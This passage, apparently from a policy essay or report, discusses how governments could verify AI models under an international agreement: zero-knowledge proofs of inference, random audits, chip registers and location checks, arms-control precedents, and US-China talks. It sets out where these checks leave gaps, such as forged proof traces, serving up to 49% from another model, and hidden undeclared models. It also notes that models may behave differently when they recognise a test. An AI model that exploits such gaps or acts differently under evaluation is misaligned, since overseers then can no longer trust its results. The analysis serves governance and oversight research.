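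These are small costs for an audit, but a company that proved every reply would need many times its present computing capacity. The verifier can instead ask for proofs of a random selection after the company has sent its replies. If a share q of them came from the wrong model and the verifier selects m, the chance of missing all of the false ones is:

(1 − q)ᵐ

For q = 1%, 459 proofs give a 99% chance of catching at least one. They would take about 1.2 hours on one H100, whether the company sent ten thousand replies or ten million. The company can produce these proofs later, because the integer model always gives the same answer to the same request.

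Each of these proofs would have to cover the whole reply, and the company must not know beforehand which replies the verifier will choose. This audit would detect routine substitution of a cheaper model, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered reply among a million.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Some methods save computing by checking only part of the model's work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds this way. The provider commits to every neuron's output for a given request. The verifier then picks a neuron in the last layer at random and checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the values of the neurons that feed into it:

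aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's output, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the network's non-linear function. The verifier then picks one of the neurons that feed into this neuron and repeats the check, working back until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons at random would be less reliable, because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers.

In tests with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, this check always detected when a model with very different behaviour had been substituted. It also caught the more deliberate forgeries that the researchers tried. But it doesn't guarantee that every step was correct. If a cheater falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096, only about one random path in 4,096 passes through it. Anchuri and colleagues consider it hard to forge a trace that passes most checks, but they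 support this with experiments, not a proof. Their protocol also reveals parts of the model, so it doesn't suit rivals who want to keep their weights secret.

Song proposes zero-knowledge spot checks of a model that runs in ordinary rounded arithmetic. The provider commits in advance to how much rounding error each operation may introduce, and the proof checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation against those limits. By default, the system guarantees only that less than half of the computation is wrong. If at least half is wrong, each random check has at most a 50% chance of missing the fault, so the probability that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

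This probability must be extremely small because a provider could privately prepare a huge number of false proofs and submit only one that happens to pass. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be at most 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the tolerated share from a half to a tenth increases the number of checks from 105 to 691 for each of three parts of the computation, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long.

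A provider could therefore serve up to 49% of its tokens from another model without breaking the default guarantee. Song argues that providers who want to save money usually replace the model entirely, which the checks would catch. That argument is reasonable for a customer worried about a cheaper substitute, but not for a government worried about one dangerous answer. The evidence is also preliminary. Song is an independent researcher, the fastest version needed 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the proof that this version hides the model is still incomplete.

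Other protocols compare the reply with a trusted copy of the model. Token-DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, checks it against predictions that a reference model generates with the same random seed, allowing for harmless rounding differences. TOPLOC, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Both are useful to an auditor who already has the weights, but an exchange of proofs is meant for parties who don't.

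*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* combines checks with methods for computing on secret data. For a single pass through Llama-2-7B, one of its protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method available in early 2026, but it doesn't offer the same guarantees.

### Changes that break the tie

A commitment identifies a set of weights, but users interact with a larger system that may include hidden instructions, tools and several models. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants emphasized proving which version of a model is running, because test results may no longer apply after the model is modified. A safety proof may also stop applying after a modification.

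Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes the weights, so the developer needs a new commitment and new safety evidence. For a model like Llama 4 Maverick, the commitment takes less than an hour, but the safety evidence can take much longer.

The developer could avoid some of this by proving the specification for a range of weights. For example, suppose every weight in the two-neuron network can change by up to 0.1. The output is still largest when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Only one neuron is active in that case, so y is at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which is below the limit of 1.5. One proof covers every network in this range, and after an update the developer only has to show in zero knowledge that the new weights lie within it. For a large network, the range would probably have to be very narrow, because small changes can build up from layer to layer.

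A proof of how the developer trained the new version would not replace a safety proof. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) is about checking how much computing a developer used for training, which companies currently report themselves. Such a proof could confirm that an update was small, but even a small update can change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

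Many providers place a system prompt, a set of instructions that users may not see, before each conversation. If the safety proof covers every possible input up to some length, it already covers every system prompt within that length. A proof for one particular system prompt s makes a narrower claim:

for every user message u: S(u, f_W(s, u))

If the provider replaces s with another prompt, it needs a new safety proof, even though the weights and their commitment haven't changed. It also has to disclose the new prompt or commit to it, so that the verifier can tell which prompt the server used. Song's proposed commitment includes the weights, the hidden prompts, the tool templates and the rule for choosing tokens, so a change to any of them would be visible as a new identifier.

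Adding a tool can make a proof obsolete. Suppose a developer proves that an assistant never calls the payment tool, and then gives it a tool that runs arbitrary code. The theorem is still true, but the assistant can now write a program that makes a payment. The parties need a new specification before anyone can write a useful proof. Tools also feed web pages, files and search results into the model, and the proof may not cover these inputs. A proof of inference can confirm that the model responded to a particular search result, but not that the result was accurate.

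Two models with valid proofs can also break a rule together. If each of two purchasing agents provably spends at most $1,000 a day, together they can still exceed a company limit of $1,500. When one model passes its output to another, their proofs can be combined only if the second proof covers every output that the first proof allows. If the models also send messages back and forth, the developer needs a property that holds after every exchange, like the invariant in the proof for binary addition. The separate proofs can be part of that argument, but someone still has to prove the claim about the whole system, and that claim can cover only models that the developer has declared.

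Changing the serving software or buying new chips doesn't require a new safety proof if the model uses integer arithmetic and still computes the same function. With rounded arithmetic, the new software or chips may add numbers in a different order or keep fewer digits. The old proof then applies only if its margin also covers the new rounding errors.

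## What an agreement between governments would need besides proofs

A government could supply a flawless safety proof for every model it has declared and still run a dangerous one that it has told nobody about. Write D for the list of declared models and R for all the models a country actually runs. Proofs can establish this statement:

for every model m in D: m meets the specification

The other side wants the same statement for every m in R, so it also needs to know that R contains nothing outside D. That depends on buildings, chips and people, and nobody can derive it from the weights of the declared models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges. A country can show that it has a certain model by committing to it and running it, but to show that it has no others, it would have to open every place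 where one could be.

A strict specification makes this problem worse. The more useful abilities a declared model must give up to pass, the more a government gains from a secret model that keeps them. It wouldn't have to train that model from scratch, since it could copy a declared model before adding the safeguards, or remove them from a copy later with a little fine-tuning.

### Declared and undeclared computing

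A file of weights is easy to hide, but a large model is useless without chips to run it. Proposals for verifying agreements therefore concentrate on computing power. Verifiers would have to check that known chips are doing what their owner declares, and make sure that there aren't many unknown chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses both tasks for an agreement that limits the size of training runs.

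One proposal for known chips is "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The share of chip-hours that inspectors must verify depends on a country's total computing power. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unverified. At about 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour, that is enough for 3.6 × 10²³ operations. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations per training run, the data centre would take more than two years to exceed it using only unverified hours. A country with 28 such data centres could do it in a month by pooling those hours. Fine-tuning or running an existing model would take far less computing.

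Inspectors can verify entries in the register by repeating some of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The operator commits to the records, the verifier later picks some at random, and the two sides examine those in a room with no connection to the outside. The proposal's second option for this step is zero-knowledge proofs, if they mature enough to become the better choice. *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a similar scheme, with special verification hardware in data centres and one shared data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart call this trusted facility "a tall order".

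A cheaper measure is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 800 GB, whereas a thousand-word reply is only a few kilobytes. A slow link can therefore carry the replies but not the corrections. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. However, developers are finding ways to train with less communication, and the restriction doesn't stop a group of chips from running an undeclared model.

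To deal with unknown chips, inspectors first need a list of existing chips. They could count the chips in data centres and install cameras there, or track chips from the factories that make them. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. If someone extracts the key, another device at the declared location can reply while the chip runs somewhere else.

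Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because few companies can make advanced chips, but that advantage is shrinking. According to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told a congressional hearing in December that he believes people are smuggling computers with its chips to China. The Chinese company Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. A complete register would therefore need the cooperation of Chinese factories and have to include smuggled chips, whose owners could face punishment for declaring them.

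*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect secret training runs and data centres, and groups them by how much they depend on the suspected country. Some need little or no access. Others need the country's permission, which is hardest to get when it has something to hide, and the rest need rules about advanced hardware.

People can also reveal violations that technical monitoring doesn't detect. An engineer who knows about a secret model can report it even if every chip is where it should be. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedents, to be effective for many kinds of claims. But the inspectors have to be able to protect the engineer, which is difficult in a state that treats disclosure as treason.

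### How the methods compare

Governments have several ways to check a declared model or workload without receiving a copy of the weights.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | What the parties must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof with a zero-knowledge layer | The committed model meets the specification for every input it covers | The specification and usually the architecture | Specification, checker and cryptography | Feasible for very small networks, but not for the safety of a large language model |
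| Zero-knowledge evaluation | The committed model reached a certain score on a test | The score, usually the architecture, and the test questions to the developer | Choice of test and cryptography | Prototypes can handle moderate tests of large models |
| Re-running sampled computations in a sealed facility | Known chips did the work their operator recorded | Only the verdict, if nothing leaks from the facility | The facility's computers and staff, and the recording devices | Designs exist, but rivals would have to build the facility together |
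| Attested chips | Which program a chip ran, or roughly where the chip is | The reported facts, and possibly the weights if someone breaks into the chip | Chip designer, manufacturer, tamper protection and secret keys | On sale in basic form, but possibly too weak against a state |
| Evaluators inside the developer | How the model and its safeguards work in practice, including problems nobody specified | Everything the evaluators see and remember | The evaluators' skill and independence, and the developer's candour | Needs no new technology, but rivals would find the access hard to accept |

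The formal proof is the only method that covers untested inputs, but evaluators are needed to notice anything missing from the specification. None of the methods can rule out an undeclared model, although evaluators who talk to staff every day may hear of one.

Combining methods of detecting violations helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each miss half of violations would together miss one in eight. But if all three rely on the same manufacturer's chips, a secret flaw in those chips could defeat them all.

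Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they examined still need years of research. One exception may be a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control its connections. They think one version could be ready in less than two years. They also warn that better security would not make tests of the models more informative, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

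An agreement would also have to specify which claim each method is meant to support. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* lists possible claims, for example that a data centre runs only a model that has passed certain evaluations, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it benefits from demand for them, but it reasonably asks governments and companies to choose the claims first, because some tools can verify only one claim.

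### Precedents in arms control

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

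Monitoring data centres would raise the same problem. If inspectors examine 1,000 honest workloads a year and 1% look suspicious, they get ten false alarms, more than even the American quota would have covered. A zero-knowledge proof could settle some of these without a visit, for example by showing that a suspicious workload used an approved program. The parties would still need a rule for the rest.

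A later treaty shows that a crude measurement can be enough for verification. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, which had a longer range and a similar first stage. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might be hidden in an SS-25's launch canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they emitted neutrons in different patterns. Inspectors could measure the neutrons outside the closed canister and tell the missiles apart without seeing either design.

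Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) applied the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object, to let an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. The inspector first obtains a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile picked at random, where a country is unlikely to keep a fake. The host country then sends neutrons through the reference and through the object under test, with an array of detectors behind each.

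The detectors' counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with whatever number will bring the final count to an agreed total. Suppose 300 neutrons should pass through a genuine warhead to one detector, and the agreed total is 1,000. The host preloads 700. A genuine warhead brings the count to 1,000 at every detector, so the inspector sees a blank picture. If 450 neutrons get through a fake, the detector shows 1,150. Real counts vary slightly at random, and the preloads have to vary in the same way so that the noise reveals nothing about the warhead.

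The host could try to cheat by preparing a second array with 550 in that detector, to match the fake. But the inspector decides at random which array goes behind which object. If the second array goes behind the reference, the reference gives 850 and the fake gives 1,150. The cheat therefore has a one in two chance of working, which falls to less than one in a thousand if they repeat the test ten times with fresh arrays. In the 2014 paper, the three researchers tested the method in computer simulations.

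Cryptography can verify the identity of software better than neutron tests can verify the identity of warheads. A cryptographic commitment identifies a set of weights exactly, with no noise and no need for a reference object that might be fake. But the warhead test shows only that two objects are the same, which is enough because everyone already agrees that warheads are dangerous. A commitment also identifies a model without showing whether it is safe.

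AI models differ from missiles in other ways too. A missile destroyed in front of inspectors is gone, but a government that deletes a model's weights in front of them may have another copy on a disk. Nobody has found a feature of dangerous models that an outsider could detect with a simple measurement, like the three warheads of the SS-20. Two models can have the same size and power consumption even if only one can help design a pathogen. Fine-tuning can also turn one into the other within days, whereas a new missile takes years.

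The War on the Rocks article draws on work by Vaynman and Volpe, who compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Computing clusters resemble silos in their size and power supply, but the same cluster can serve customers, scientists and the military. More efficient algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a training run within a fixed computing limit could produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

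*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that suitable preparations could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. One preparation is to develop affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets. Another is to set up an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to. The conclusion applies to AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, and applies less well to a stolen or copied model that needs only a few.

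### Whether more assurance exposes more

The War on the Rocks article argues that solving one problem of AI verification can worsen another. In its example, the United States and China agree to declare every large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. To check that a run stays below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how fast the monitored country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work.

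Limiting the information a country shares leaves more doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI can detect violations more reliably, but it can also combine harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use to infer a laboratory's schedule. A country also has to consider what future AI might extract from the reports it hands over today. The author proposes that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can confirm that only the agreed information leaves its facilities. The author considers it still conjecture that this is possible against a hostile state.

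Cryptography offers a partial solution. According to Lawfare, it would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Extra rounds of a zero-knowledge proof make the verifier more certain that the prover isn't cheating, without revealing any additional information.

The parties can also hide the timing and number of training runs. If a laboratory sent a proof after each run, the dates would reveal its schedule. It could instead keep its records private and, on the first day of each month, send one proof that all of the previous month's runs complied with the rules. The other side would receive the same kind of message however many runs took place.

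The parties can guard against future analysis by choosing a commitment that hides its contents from any computer, however powerful. The same fingerprint fits every possible set of weights with some choice of the random number r, so the fingerprint alone contains no information about which set is the real one. However, a prover with unlimited computing power could find another set of weights and another r to match, so the commitment is binding only if the prover can't do that computation at the time. This tradeoff usually suits governments, because a commitment has to prevent cheating only while the agreement relies on it, whereas a secret may be valuable for decades. Some zero-knowledge proofs offer the same lasting secrecy, but the parties would have to choose them deliberately.

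These methods protect the data that goes into a proof but can't show that the data is complete. If a laboratory leaves a secret cluster out of its records, the monthly proof is still valid, and the other side needs inspectors, recording devices or informants to find the cluster. The War on the Rocks author worries most about these sources of information. Cryptography also can't hide a power station from a satellite. It therefore reduces how much a government must expose to give assurance about declared models, but does much less to reduce it for undeclared ones.

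### Running the agreement

A treaty that relies on proofs needs an institution to maintain the specification. Rival governments will disagree about what the text means, because harm is hard to define, and they will want to change it when new dangers appear. If both governments must approve every change, either can block a correction that would hurt its own models. If a joint committee can change the text by majority vote, a government's best model may suddenly no longer comply. As a compromise, a committee could add urgent prohibitions that lapse after a few months unless both governments confirm them.

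The War on the Rocks article describes a jointly governed technical secretariat that compares reports of chip use with inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. The secretariat could also maintain the proof checkers. It would publish their exact code and record which version accepted each proof. If someone found a bug that let false statements pass, the secretariat would run the corrected checker on all earlier proofs.

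After a bug in the proof checker is fixed, the secretariat can't run the corrected checker on a formal proof that the developer has kept secret. The developer has to keep that formal proof and produce a new zero-knowledge proof that the corrected checker accepts it. An agreement should set a deadline for this, since a developer that had exploited the bug would have a reason to delay.

A government that discovers such a bug may also prefer to keep it secret and use it, as intelligence agencies do with flaws in ordinary software. Independent checkers make each bug less useful. The secretariat could also offer a reward for reporting bugs, but no reward is likely to match what a state could gain from an undetectable false proof.

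The treaty must also specify what happens when a proof is missing. An invalid proof is suspicious, but a missing one may only mean that the prover's computers ran out of time, and some safe networks may have no short proof. Requiring a proof of general safety before deployment would currently forbid every large language model. The treaty could instead let the developer offer other evidence, such as inspections and tests, but a government with an unsafe model would then choose that option. The parties could demand proofs only for properties that can be proved with current tools, like the behaviour of a gate in front of a DNA synthesiser, and require inspections for the rest.

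No court can force a powerful state to switch off a model. If a state breaks the agreement, the other side can withdraw, stop selling it chips or build its own dangerous model. These responses may come too late, because copying a model's weights takes hours and diplomacy takes months. Checks that block an action are therefore more useful than penalties wherever the other side controls something the model needs.

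*Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China under another treaty, alongside two Chinese authorities in ministries led by the Communist Party. The essay presents this as a useful precedent because it provides technical checks without an independent national regulator. But AI inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, have no material to weigh and seal.

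A domestic regulator depends less on proofs than a foreign government does, because it can enter a company's offices, question staff under threat of penalty and forbid a release. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all introduced audits by oversight bodies, with developers reporting on their own systems. It adds that such reports don't replace external verification. Proofs could still help a regulator whose staff shouldn't handle valuable weights. A regulator's findings may convince a foreign government less than they convince the public at home, because the foreign government has to trust the regulator as well as the company.

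### Why a leading country would join

A country that is behind has an obvious reason to want limits and early warnings. The leader's reasons are less clear. Suppose that it expects an agreement to reduce the probability of a catastrophe from p to p′. If the catastrophe would cost it L, and joining costs it C in delays, exposed secrets and lost advantage, then joining pays when:

(p − p′) · L > C

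An agreement that lowers the risk from 5% to 3% is worth joining only if the leader would give up less than 2% of L. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce C, because the leader exposes less. They reduce p′ only if the rival can't evade the agreement by using undeclared models, so without a register of chips, even a good proof system may not change the leader's decision.

The War on the Rocks article argues that no technology helps if a large enough lead in AI would give its owner a permanent advantage. C is then enormous for the leader, and monitoring would only warn its rival. Nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and an AI race may have no such balance. Reciprocal warning is attractive when neither side is sure that a lead will last. The leader might also stay out because, as Scher and Thiergart mention, the United States might not need an international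 agreement, at least for a while, if export controls and strong security kept advanced AI development within its borders.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, argue from the opposite premise. They think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, in which case L is enormous for the leader too. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some dangerous research, and would verify compliance because the parties don't trust each other. Whether a leader joins may therefore depend more on what it believes about the danger than on the quality of any proof.

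### Where the United States and China stand

The idea of replacing trust with proof has supporters in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes that countries did not wait to trust each other before agreeing to arms control in the Cold War, and should not wait on AI safety either. Dong mentions mathematical proofs about code written by AI, and cryptography that shows something happened without revealing a model's weights. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries should decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require.

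Dong says Beijing distrusts the present system because American companies test their own closed models against standards written mostly in America, and because the language of safety is also used to justify export controls. Dong admits that a safety pledge without external verification is worth little to Washington. Dong doesn't expect technology to remove the politics, since governments will still argue about red lines and test data. A single certificate is also not enough, because developers update models quickly and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An exchange of proofs could partly address these concerns, because both sides can run the same checker, but only if Chinese experts had helped to write the specification.

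*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. In the comparison above, evaluators inside a developer would fit under oversight, formal and zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and attested chips under infrastructure. Calling them complementary is sensible, since proofs can't find undeclared models and inspectors can't test every input. Shih and colleagues add that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that the two countries need research on verification tools both can trust.

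Official talks are at a much earlier stage. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a first round in Geneva in 2024 made no meaningful progress, and diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. In September 2026, the two governments set up a new dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it as part of the trade negotiations, according to China's Ministry of Commerce in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). Both governments' official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also announce a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

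Even an incident channel requires definitions that the two sides don't yet share. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, says the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then on what to report and how quickly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government first needs a domestic system that obliges its companies to report serious incidents. These tasks are much simpler than writing a formal specification, and the parties would need the results to write one anyway.

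On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A proof would be of little use for now, because the two governments haven't defined a major military action or specified how much a human has to do.

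After returning to Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Before the summit, the Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan told reporters that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he also thought that Trump could approve talks more easily because he was confident in the American lead, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. This only partly fits the calculation above, since a country confident in its lead may talk more freely because it loses little by talking.

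The dialogue could still help prepare for an agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use it to develop joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification measures. As a modest first step, both countries could test the same proof checker on a harmless public model and try to make the checker accept a false proof, without having to reveal anything about their own models.

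A register of chips would be harder to negotiate, because chips are also the main subject of the trade conflict. Anews reports that the United States has introduced new controls against smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries. China's foreign ministry replied on 4 December by warning against a "technological iron curtain". A Chinese official asked to list every advanced chip in the country would have to consider that Washington could use the list to tighten its controls.
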